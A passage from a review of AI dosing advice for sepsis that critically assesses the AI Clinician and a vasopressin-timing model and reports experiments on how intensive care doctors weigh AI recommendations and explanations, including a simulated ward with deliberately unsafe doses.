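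Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, suspected that the method favoured the least sick patients. In most runs of their own version, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than what the doctors had done. The developers replied that the no-drug estimate counts only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, and that the AI Clinician is quite different from that policy because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and far fewer patients. The reply explains the no-drug result, but it also confirms that the method can make withholding treatment look better than giving it. The same bias could favour the AI Clinician in a less obvious way.

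Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, but the published figures weaken this as support for the system. Vasopressor doses matched 58% of the time. Patients received no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the system would have given none 70% of the time, so the two must have agreed on none at least 53% of the time. Nearly all the matches were therefore periods in which neither the doctor nor the system gave the drug, and patients who need no vasopressor are usually less sick. The developers point out another weakness. They averaged the dose differences for each patient, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

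The system has also been criticized for assuming that a patient's future depends only on the current state and treatment, not on how the patient got there. Two patients with the same readings can land in the same state although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, call this state aliasing. Komorowski and colleagues defended their model by using it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' treatment policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. This close match shows that the model can reproduce average results under treatment doctors already give, but not that it can predict what would happen under a different dose, which a doctor considering that dose needs to know.

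Jeter and colleagues also objected to the 4-hour time steps, because blood pressure can collapse within minutes. The developers agreed that 4 hours was coarse and called it a compromise given the available data.

The last dispute was over doses far from usual practice, including vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. The developers answered that doctors' habits are not a gold standard, and cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment brought shock under control more often. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it at most 5% of the time. Unusual advice could be the most valuable thing such a system offers, but a doctor would need to know how many past patients had received the dose.

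The developers conceded that this first model might have learned some wrong decisions and was far from ready for clinical use. Several of them later assessed the system's safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment.

### Hospital evaluation and newer systems

*Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022) reported that the AI Clinician had entered prospective evaluation in four UK intensive care units. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, November 2023) described that evaluation as ongoing. Most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026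 review.

The most prominent recent system, described in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), was trained to make a narrower decision. Each hour, it decides whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors can add to noradrenaline, but it does not set the vasopressin dose. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when noradrenaline reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, another 2026 review, describes the best timing as uncertain.

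The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. In the evaluation, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. The model also recommended starting vasopressin earlier, at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the model's, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower.

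Kalimouttou and colleagues applied SHAP to the model's own recommendations, which is closer to what a doctor needs than an explanation of a patient's group. The most important factors were the time since shock began, an organ failure score, the noradrenaline dose and the lactate level. Doctors can learn from this which factors generally influence the recommendations, but not what the model was trained to achieve. That matters here because the reward combined survival with short-term improvements such as a lower noradrenaline dose.

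According to Murray and colleagues, the model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a reduction in noradrenaline. Ignoring the discount for later results, 20 reductions would cancel out a death. Vasopressin tends to reduce the need for noradrenaline, so the model could gain points for starting it even in a patient who later died. A doctor who saw only that starting vasopressin had the higher Q-value would naturally, and perhaps wrongly, think it gave the patient a better chance of survival.

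The link with lower mortality also lost statistical significance when the researchers weighted all parts of the reward equally, used 2-hour steps, or gave later results somewhat less weight. Murray and colleagues note that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found at most a small effect on mortality, with a relative risk of 0.95 and a confidence interval that includes the possibility of no benefit. They also criticise the simple rules that the model outperformed. One delayed vasopressin until the noradrenaline dose exceeded 0.7, far later than guidelines suggest, so outperforming it is weak evidence for the model. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

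A randomised trial will provide better evidence on timing. The trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (2025), compares hospitals that start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute with hospitals that wait until 0.4. If the lower threshold saves lives, the result will support the model's general tendency to recommend starting early. It won't show that the model can pick the right hour for a particular patient, since every patient in a group has the same threshold. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the developers plan to use the model in real clinical settings.

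Hilders and colleagues are working on the memory problem with a new sepsis system, discussed in *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling* (Yoon and Shah, 2026). The system combines reinforcement learning with a neural network that carries information forward from earlier readings. This could help to separate the recovering patient from the one getting worse. The network may also make the recommendation harder to explain, because it has no fixed list of states for which a doctor could count past patients.

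A model that does better than doctors on average may not give good advice in the cases where doctors most want it. Across 6,928 past patients, the case-comparison model in *Indirect Influences* scored 2.97 points better than doctors' actual treatment on a scale that combined survival with changes in organ failure. Where the plausible treatments differed widely, it scored 1.43 points worse than the doctors. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other cases was statistically significant. Severity of illness alone made no such difference. The researchers suggest that software could flag these complex cases and present its advice differently in them.

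## Two studies of intensive care doctors: does an explanation change the dose?

In 2023, two research groups published experiments in which intensive care doctors decided how to treat sepsis patients with the AI Clinician's advice on screen. Nagendran and colleagues, in London, measured how much the advice changed the doses doctors chose, and whether an explanation changed them any further. Sivaraman and colleagues, in Pittsburgh, had clinicians think aloud to follow how each one used the advice. The Pittsburgh group has since published two follow-ups with a newer model.

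### How far the doses moved

The London experiment had 86 doctors, from junior trainees to consultants. Each worked through 16 cases on a computer and chose fluid and vasopressor rates for the next hour. The first four were practice cases, the same for everyone. The other 12 came from a set of 24 real patients in the Boston hospital records. The researchers chose half of the 24 so that the AI's doses would sometimes agree with what the original doctors had given and sometimes differ, and the other half to represent the records as a whole.

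Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In the baseline condition, they saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw either a chart of the doses past doctors had given to patients in the same state, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation that listed five pieces of patient data. Because different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, the researchers could compare the doses chosen for that patient. The shifts in the table are average differences from the baseline doses.

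| What the doctor saw besides the patient's data | Fluid shift (ml/h) | p-value | Vasopressor shift (micrograms/kg/min) | p-value | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | – | – | – | – | 83 s |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 | 83 s |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 79 s |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 83 s |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the extra information had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the AI's dose influenced prescriptions. Adding an explanation did not measurably increase that influence. With the explanation, the fluid shift was 5 ml/h smaller and the vasopressor shift was the same.

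The shifts are measured without regard to direction, so 50 ml/h more and 50 ml/h less both count as 50. Because different doctors choose different doses, some shift would appear even if the extra information had no effect. This may be why the 70 ml/h shift for other doctors' doses was not significant. The results also don't show that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues, because the AI gave a single number, while the chart of past doses covered a wide range that probably included the dose each doctor would have prescribed anyway.

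The results with and without an explanation were nearly identical, but the comparison is also imprecise. Nagendran and colleagues report tests of each condition against the baseline, but not of the two AI conditions against each other. The fluid shifts had standard deviations of 83 ml/h without the explanation and 60 ml/h with it. If those figures describe the spread across the 24 patients, a rough calculation puts the explanation's effect anywhere between 46 ml/h less and 36 ml/h more. The experiment could easily have missed an effect a third as large as the effect of the AI's dose.

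An average shift can also hide useful effects, as overall acceptance did for explanation B in the invented example. Doctors may have followed good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely.

### Why the explanation may have failed

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Doctors may already have followed the AI's dose as far as they were willing to, so an explanation had no further effect. That is hard to reconcile with the later simulation by Festor and colleagues, in which doctors changed their prescription in only 46% of trials after seeing the AI's dose, although they may have agreed with it from the start in some of the others. Doctors may also have tired of making repeated demanding decisions and adopted a rule of thumb, such as never looking at the explanation.

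The completion times fit that second idea only loosely. Doctors took four seconds longer per case with the explanation than with the AI's dose alone, a difference well within chance. The researchers timed each case as a whole, so the times don't show whether doctors read the list quickly or skipped it. If they read and used it, the small difference is good news for urgent care.

A more convincing reason is that the explanation was poor. Several doctors commented afterwards that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible, which is unsurprising given how the researchers built the list. It showed the five readings, out of more than 40, that were closest to the average for the patient's state. But a reading close to that average can be just as close to the average for most other states. A normal sodium level might therefore top the list even though it did little to put the patient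 in that state. An alarming lactate level could be missing because it was somewhat above the state's average. Even a good account of why the patient was in that state would not have explained the dose.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested something very similar in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They had 25 intensive care fellows (doctors in specialist training) think aloud while working through four difficult sepsis cases with various kinds of AI information. One display listed the features that the patient shared most consistently with similar past patients. The researchers saw no sign that this list influenced anyone.

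The display also listed what was unusual about the patient, and this did affect decisions. For one woman, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan was normal. Four of the five fellows who saw this looked for other signs of heart trouble, decided that the valve problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. The numbers are tiny, but it makes sense that unusual features affected decisions more than typical ones, because they can give a doctor something to check in the patient's record.

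Just mentioning a treatment could have a larger effect than either list. In the case of a man who had received a lot of fluid, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid through the urine. Twelve of the 19 fellows who saw one of these displays considered giving a diuretic, and nine of them did. One of the six fellows who saw no AI display considered it.

Nagendran and colleagues point out a problem that may remain even if explanations improve. An AI could be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors don't see, but doctors may find a faithful explanation of such a pattern implausible.

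### Ratings of usefulness

The London doctors found the explanations of little use. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated their usefulness at 2.22 on average and consultants at 1.97. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not prescribe closer to the doses that came with an explanation. Enthusiasm for AI, measured beforehand, had no statistically significant relation to how closely doctors followed the AI, and years of experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

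Nagendran and colleagues conclude that doctors' own reports are a doubtful way to judge whether an explanation works. They are right if "works" means "changes the dose". But a doctor could sincerely find an explanation useful because it helped them reject a recommended dose, so the lack of correlation between ratings and dose changes doesn't make the ratings meaningless.

The Pittsburgh experiment found a related gap between ratings and decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 24 clinicians, 15 of them attending physicians, the most senior grade. Each clinician decided on treatment for four real patients. The researchers had picked moments when the AI Clinician's recommendation differed from what past clinicians had most often done. For the first patient, clinicians had no AI advice. For the second, they saw the recommendation as text. For the third, a chart also showed which patient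 data had most influenced the choice of state. For the fourth, the chart instead compared five possible treatments, with the AI's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it.

On a 7-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the chart of patient data than with text alone, and rated its benefit to their confidence 1.08 points higher. The chart of alternative treatments produced smaller, statistically nonsignificant increases. Because the displays always came in the same order, growing familiarity with the AI could explain part of the rise. The displays made no significant difference to clinicians' ratings of their confidence in the treatment they had chosen. Clinicians rated cases as harder with the chart of alternatives than with no AI.

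The clinicians' decisions hardly changed. They agreed with the AI on both drugs about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation. With 24 decisions per display, that is ten decisions instead of eight.

Agreement was also a crude measure, because clinicians chose only whether to increase, decrease or leave each drug as it was. In two of the four cases, most attending physicians had chosen the same directions as the AI without seeing its advice. A clinician who wanted to give a litre of fluid would have counted as agreeing with a recommendation to give 75 mL, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water" on the patient. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations changed the size of the dose, which the London experiment did measure.

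Reviews of the wider literature also report more change in what clinicians say than in what they do. Of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported more trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the AI, and 11 reported a positive change in observed behaviour. Part of that difference may come from what the studies measured. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another 2026 review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally led clinicians to accept more incorrect advice.

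### Following half a recommendation

The Pittsburgh recordings help explain why agreement moved so little. Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the AI in every decision. Three decided case by case whether to adopt the whole recommendation or make their own decision. Two relied on the AI for at least part of every decision. The other 12 negotiated, taking some parts of a recommendation and changing or dropping others.

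One negotiator first decided to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then looked at the record again, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and added a little. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, negotiators agreed with its recommendation for one drug but not the other. Others accepted the treatment but changed the amount or timing. Negotiators, who treated the advice as one more piece of evidence, rated the AI's usefulness 4.6 out of 7 on average, while the other clinicians rated it 2.8. Seniority did not seem to matter much, and both clinicians who relied on the AI were attending physicians.

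Negotiators used the charts to decide how seriously to take a recommendation, but the chart of patient data could not tell them which half to keep. The chart of alternatives was better suited to that. One clinician had planned to restart a vasopressor, saw that very few past clinicians had done so, and gave fluid instead. (This shows how the chart persuaded them, not that past clinicians were right.)

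Software with only approve and reject buttons would record such decisions badly. The clinician who added fluid to the recommended vasopressor could have pressed reject, although the AI had supplied half of the treatment. If they had instead pressed approve and ordered the fluid separately, the log would have shown full agreement. The buttons might also push clinicians who would have weighed each drug separately to accept or reject the whole recommendation. To measure the AI's influence, a hospital would need to record the dose and start time of each drug, and what the clinician had planned before seeing the advice.

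Partial acceptance also makes the estimated value of a policy less reliable, because the estimate assumes that the patient gets both recommended doses. In the invented example from the previous section, the AI Clinician recommended 100 mL of fluid with noradrenaline at 0.15, which had a Q-value of 67.3. Suppose the doctor had planned 350 mL and no noradrenaline, with a Q-value of 58.0. If the doctor accepts the smaller amount of fluid but refuses the noradrenaline, the patient gets a combination that neither the doctor nor the AI proposed. Its Q-value could be far below 58, because so little fluid may make sense only with a drug that keeps blood pressure up.

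Half a recommendation would be a safe compromise if the values of the two drugs simply added up. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) proposes writing the Q-value as a sum of separate parts, which for two drugs gives

Q(state, fluid, vasopressor) = q₁(state, fluid) + q₂(state, vasopressor)

If the values of the two drugs' doses add up, the best combination contains the best dose of each drug. Switching only one drug to the recommended dose then can't lower the estimated value of the doctor's original plan. In the example, the mixed treatment would have a value between 58.0 and 67.3. But fluids and vasopressors both raise blood pressure, so how much a patient needs of one depends on how much they get of the other. The AI Clinician's method does not rely on the values adding up, and a doctor who sees only the recommended pair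 can't tell the estimated value of adopting just one of the two doses.

The Q-value also assumes that doctors follow the system's recommendations at every later step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, worked out what can happen when they do so only some of the time. In their model,

actual policy = θ × algorithm's policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice

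where θ is the level of adherence, from 0 to 1. They showed that even rare departures can make the results arbitrarily worse than those of either the algorithm or usual practice alone. This could happen, for example, if a treatment helps only when a particular second treatment follows it. In other cases, the mixture does better than either policy. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore choose recommendations to suit the adherence that the developer expects. Their model has the doctor switch between whole policies, so it does not cover a doctor who accepts one dose and refuses the other at the same moment.

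Plans to delay a recommended drug are also hard to evaluate. One Pittsburgh clinician did not object to a recommended vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. In the 2026 think-aloud sessions, Sivaraman and colleagues again heard fellows make a recommended drug conditional on the patient's response to fluid. Such a plan may improve on the AI Clinician's advice, but the system cannot check this because it has no Q-value for "fluid now, then a vasopressor if that fails".

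### Whether the changes were improvements

Neither of the 2023 experiments can show that the AI or its explanations led to better treatment. No correct dose was known, so a shift of 90 ml/h is evidence that clinicians were influenced, but the influence could have been helpful or harmful. The Pittsburgh researchers also compared the clinicians' choices with what most attending physicians chose without AI. Full agreement with that majority fell from 63% without the AI to 50% with it, which was not statistically significant. Even a statistically significant fall would show only that clinicians had moved away from usual practice, which the AI is supposed to improve.

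The group's newest experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, could also measure the quality of physicians' choices because an expert panel had rated every available treatment beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 228 physicians to receive one type of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a top-rated treatment in 56.3% of decisions. They would have chosen one in only 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. The difference between 56.3% and the unaided rate of 47.1% was not statistically significant.

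Physicians seem to have overcome the poor advice largely by accepting it in part. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid of fluid and vasopressor choices and looked at those one step away from the recommended treatment. When the advice was good, physicians who received it chose these neighbouring treatments 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. When it was poor, they chose them 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5%, although this increase could be due to chance. With poor advice, a neighbouring treatment was also far more likely to be top-rated than one further away.

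However, physicians did not always adapt bad advice. They chose the AI's exact recommendation 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. The researchers also added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data. With only six cases, the apparent benefit of moving one step away depends heavily on where the experts' favourite treatments happened to lie on the grid.

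More information did not lead to better decisions. Physicians who saw several options to consider chose a top-rated treatment 47.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. But the researchers did not vary the explanation. Every physician who saw a single recommendation also saw a note that this treatment had the lowest risk of death among similar patients. Across all three types of advice, 23 physicians wrote afterwards that they wanted a causal explanation. The model could not have provided a faithful one, because death rates among similar past patients can differ for reasons other than the treatment.

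## A simulated ward: do doctors stop unsafe doses?

In its next experiment, the London group got around the lack of a known correct dose by including some doses that almost any specialist would consider dangerous. Festor and colleagues reported what the doctors decided. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reported where the doctors looked while deciding. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence.

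### Six patients and an invented AI

Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each did a round of six patients with sepsis in a simulated ward at Imperial College. The patient was a mannequin that the doctor could examine. The doctor also had a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A member of the research team played a nurse and gave standard answers.

The doctor assessed the patient and chose rates of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. A large screen by the bed then showed the AI's doses with all four kinds of explanation described earlier: the gap in Q-values, the predicted change in the risk of death, feature importance and similar cases. The doctor could then revise their own doses. They could ask for a senior doctor's help, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves, both before and after seeing the AI's doses.

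Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They asked this separately because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it would endanger the patient. So a doctor who didn't stop a dose would not necessarily have prescribed it.

The researchers wrote all 228 recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. They told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. Of the recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe, meaning that the dose of fluid, noradrenaline or both was far too high or far too low. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose of a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. Other specialists who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with these labels 93%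 of the time. Every doctor's first patient came with a safe recommendation, to build some trust in the system.

### How many unsafe doses got through

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts doctors who let the dose continue and asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume, reasonably, that the senior doctor would most likely have stopped it. The 29% doesn't include requests for help, so it should be compared with the 83%. Doctors asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so including those requests would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%, depending on how many of those doses the doctors also stopped.

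Suppose a hospital's software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, and doctors stop them at these rates:

| | Safe doses (90) | Unsafe doses (10) | All doses (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 26.1 | 8.3 | 34.4 |
| Let through | 63.9 | 1.7 | 65.6 |

On average, 1.7 unsafe doses would get through, and 76% of the doses that doctors stopped would have been safe. In the experiment, that share was about 41%, because a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, it would be 97%. Doctors who almost never have a good reason to stop a dose might become less watchful, so they may not keep stopping 83% of unsafe doses over months of working with a mostly safe system.

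Stopping a safe dose does little harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good. But developers build systems like the AI Clinician hoping to improve on what doctors usually do, and if they succeed, stopping 26 safe doses out of 90 loses a good part of the benefit. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that does better than doctors on average will sometimes recommend unusual doses, and the doctor has to work out which are improvements and which are mistakes.

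Even so, these doctors clearly told safe doses from unsafe ones. They let through 71% of the safe doses and 17% of the unsafe ones, a gap of 54 points. The study can't show how much of that gap is due to the explanations, because every doctor saw them with every recommendation.

The 83% is also probably higher than a hospital should expect. The researchers chose extreme doses, and more doctors would presumably miss a smaller error, such as a dose twice what it should be. The doctors also worked without time pressure or interruptions, and those in the eye-tracking analysis took 5.4 minutes per patient on average. They had all settled on their own dose before seeing the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with.

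### Refusing a dose and still moving towards it

The yes-or-no question about stopping doesn't capture all of the unsafe recommendations' influence. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation and by 0.01 after a safe one. Fluid rates shifted less after unsafe recommendations, by 40 ml/h compared with 80 after safe ones. Festor and colleagues attribute the difference to the unsafe recommendations, which had badly wrong doses of one or both drugs.

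The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. This is not reassuring, because the same weight changes a prescription more when the recommended dose is further from the doctor's initial one. A doctor may well say they would stop the AI's dose and still prescribe far more than they first intended.

Most doctors stayed well away from the unsafe doses. Among the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data, the final noradrenaline dose differed from the AI's recommendation by an average of 0.30 when the recommendation was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe.

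The doctors most influenced by unsafe recommendations also tended to ask for help. For one patient, the unsafe recommendation clearly shifted the group's noradrenaline doses, but the effect seemed to disappear among doctors who had not asked for a senior or second opinion. Overall, doctors wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw the AI's doses, and in 57% after they saw an unsafe one.

Doctors with less than five years of intensive care experience asked for help 70% of the time, compared with 28% for the more senior doctors. The juniors stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations themselves, and the seniors stopped 83%. These rates can't combine to give the published overall rate of 83%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. If requests for help also count as catching an unsafe dose, the juniors caught 94% and the seniors 91%. Neither difference in catching unsafe doses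 was statistically significant. The juniors' 94% depends on a senior doctor being free to answer, which is least certain at night and in an emergency. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might use some tools only where they can get senior advice.

### A nurse who argues back

For one of each doctor's two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind after they had said whether they would stop the dose. Of the 38 doctors, 36 stuck to their decision. The other two, both junior, had said they would stop the unsafe dose, but the nurse talked them into letting it run.

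With so few doctors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. It could also be quite different on a real ward, where the person arguing might be an experienced nurse the junior doctor has learned to trust.

Festor and colleagues report that the nurse talked about the technology's benefits and limits and the legal position. If the script kept to those points, the two doctors gave way without hearing anything new about the patient. The researchers think a short briefing on the same points beforehand could have kept the doctors from giving way, though they didn't test this. Most experiments on AI advice leave out such conversations because each participant works alone at a screen.

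### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for only 19 of them. Senior doctors made up 32% of those 19, compared with 55% of the whole group, so the gaze results mostly describe juniors. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so the doctors evidently noticed that something was wrong. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommended dose.

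That conclusion is a little too strong. The experiment found no measurable increase in attention to the explanations, but the researchers' own calculation suggests that it had too little statistical power for this comparison and could easily have missed a real increase. If 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations on the screen, or nearly 30%.

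Doctors also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign in this that the doctors wanted to find out why the AI had gone wrong. However, the doctors had just finished examining the patient. A doctor who remembers that the blood pressure is high doesn't need to check the monitor again to see that a large increase in noradrenaline is a bad idea.

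Where doctors looked is a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them. Relative to the space each explanation took up, they looked most at the similar past cases, about six times as much as chance would predict. Yet they rated this explanation the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations as a whole. The past cases contained a lot of text, so the doctors may have needed longer to read them. People also tend to blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's displays, compared with 12 while looking at the patient, monitor and chart, so they may have been concentrating less on the displays.

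A bigger problem for the gaze results is that the researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. If the feature list put low blood pressure and high lactate at the top, a doctor would have seen that list whether the recommended dose was sensible or a massive overdose. The list couldn't help a doctor tell the two apart, so a doctor lost nothing by ignoring it. The explanations also couldn't be faithful, because there was no system whose workings they could describe.

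The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation and say that they kept the explanations constant to avoid needing many more groups of doctors. As a result, the experiment did not test the main hope for explanations, that a fault in the system will show up in the explanation and alert the doctor. It does show that most doctors can catch an extreme dose without help from the explanation.

That hope may be too optimistic. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which people outside medicine followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. They may have taken the presence of any explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. The insulin study by He and colleagues suggests otherwise, since scrambled explanations reduced the benefit to clinicians. But the benefit score in that study combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the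 drop may reflect only lower confidence.

### Can an explanation vouch for one dose?

Well before these results, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that clinicians should not expect explanations to protect them from errors in individual cases. The article accepts that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general. But clinicians usually can't tell whether an explanation is sensible for a particular patient, so they fall back on intuition. Even a correct account of how the system reached its answer doesn't show that the answer is right. The article therefore argues that developers should test the system thoroughly on enough patients, including patients from other hospitals, and that clinicians should rely on the results of those tests.

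The argument applies well to doses, because the explanation "The AI relied mainly on lactate and blood pressure" can be true of both a recommendation of 0.15 and one ten times as high.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in that area, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Each item in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so if the software reports that it relied on the patient's weight and glucose, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense.

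This reply is partly right, since dosing systems do mostly use items like these, but a list of influential items doesn't show whether the system turned the right weight into the right amount. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. For example, a doctor who reads that high lactate "led to" more noradrenaline could take this as evidence that noradrenaline helps patients with high lactate.

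Those who put validation first often compare AI to medicines. Doctors prescribe paracetamol and metformin because experience and trials have shown that they work, although nobody fully understands how. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the arguments in 34 publications and finds neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. A common objection to the comparison is that a drug's effect carries over between hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. An eye-screening model that had outperformed specialists during development could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor.

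Blackman and Veerapen are not convinced by this answer. They suggest that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data, much as with the participants in a drug trial. This requires knowing how the developers built and tested the system, but not an explanation of each output. The suggestion is sensible and would identify a patient very unlike the training data, but it would miss a slipped blood pressure sensor or a badly estimated Q-value in an otherwise typical patient.

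Validation is also difficult for dosing systems, because estimates from old records are unreliable, as the dispute over the AI Clinician showed. Solid evidence would require a randomised trial with real patients. Cinà and colleagues point out that trials are slow and expensive, and that their patients often differ from those in everyday practice. They call the choice between validation and explanation false, because a hospital can demand both. Explanations could also help before a trial starts, by letting developers discard a model whose reasoning is medically implausible. Swartout found the digitalis program's myxedema error in roughly this way.

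*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends explanations that a separate program produces after the fact, such as SHAP charts. Critics object that these only approximate what the system did. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, and doctors rely on them anyway. The nurse in the simulation shows that human arguments can mislead doctors too. This is a fair reason not to hold software to a higher standard than people, but it doesn't make misleading explanations safer.

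Their best evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's answer alone. They were more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. So an explanation can help clinicians tell good advice from bad, at least when they can check it by looking. Doctors can't check a dose the way radiologists can check a highlighted patch of lung.

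Hatherley and colleagues also cite work by Wang and Yin, who found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. For dosing, explanations that do this seem more promising than another list of factors. A doctor who can predict that the software would halve the noradrenaline if the blood pressure were 10 points higher can judge whether the software responds sensibly to blood pressure. They could also see how much the recommended dose depends on a reading they don't quite trust.

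### Better explanations, mostly untested

Recent evidence only modestly supports current explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that whether the AI's advice was correct affected clinicians more consistently than whether it came with an explanation. In the insulin study, accuracy was higher when the AI's dose came with an explanation, but the difference could have been due to chance.

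Clinicians may also catch bad advice without help from an explanation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* suggests that physicians improved on poor recommendations because the advice prompted them to reconsider their own assessment. If so, an explanation could help by making doctors look at the patient again, whether or not it justifies the dose.

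Sivaraman and colleagues saw signs of this in their think-aloud sessions. When the screen showed that most other doctors had chosen the same treatment, many of the fellows began to doubt their first choice. Once they were open to alternatives, risk estimates for different treatment plans helped them compare. The researchers consider these displays ready for a quantitative test, which would also have to check whether doubt leads doctors to better doses or only to more popular ones.

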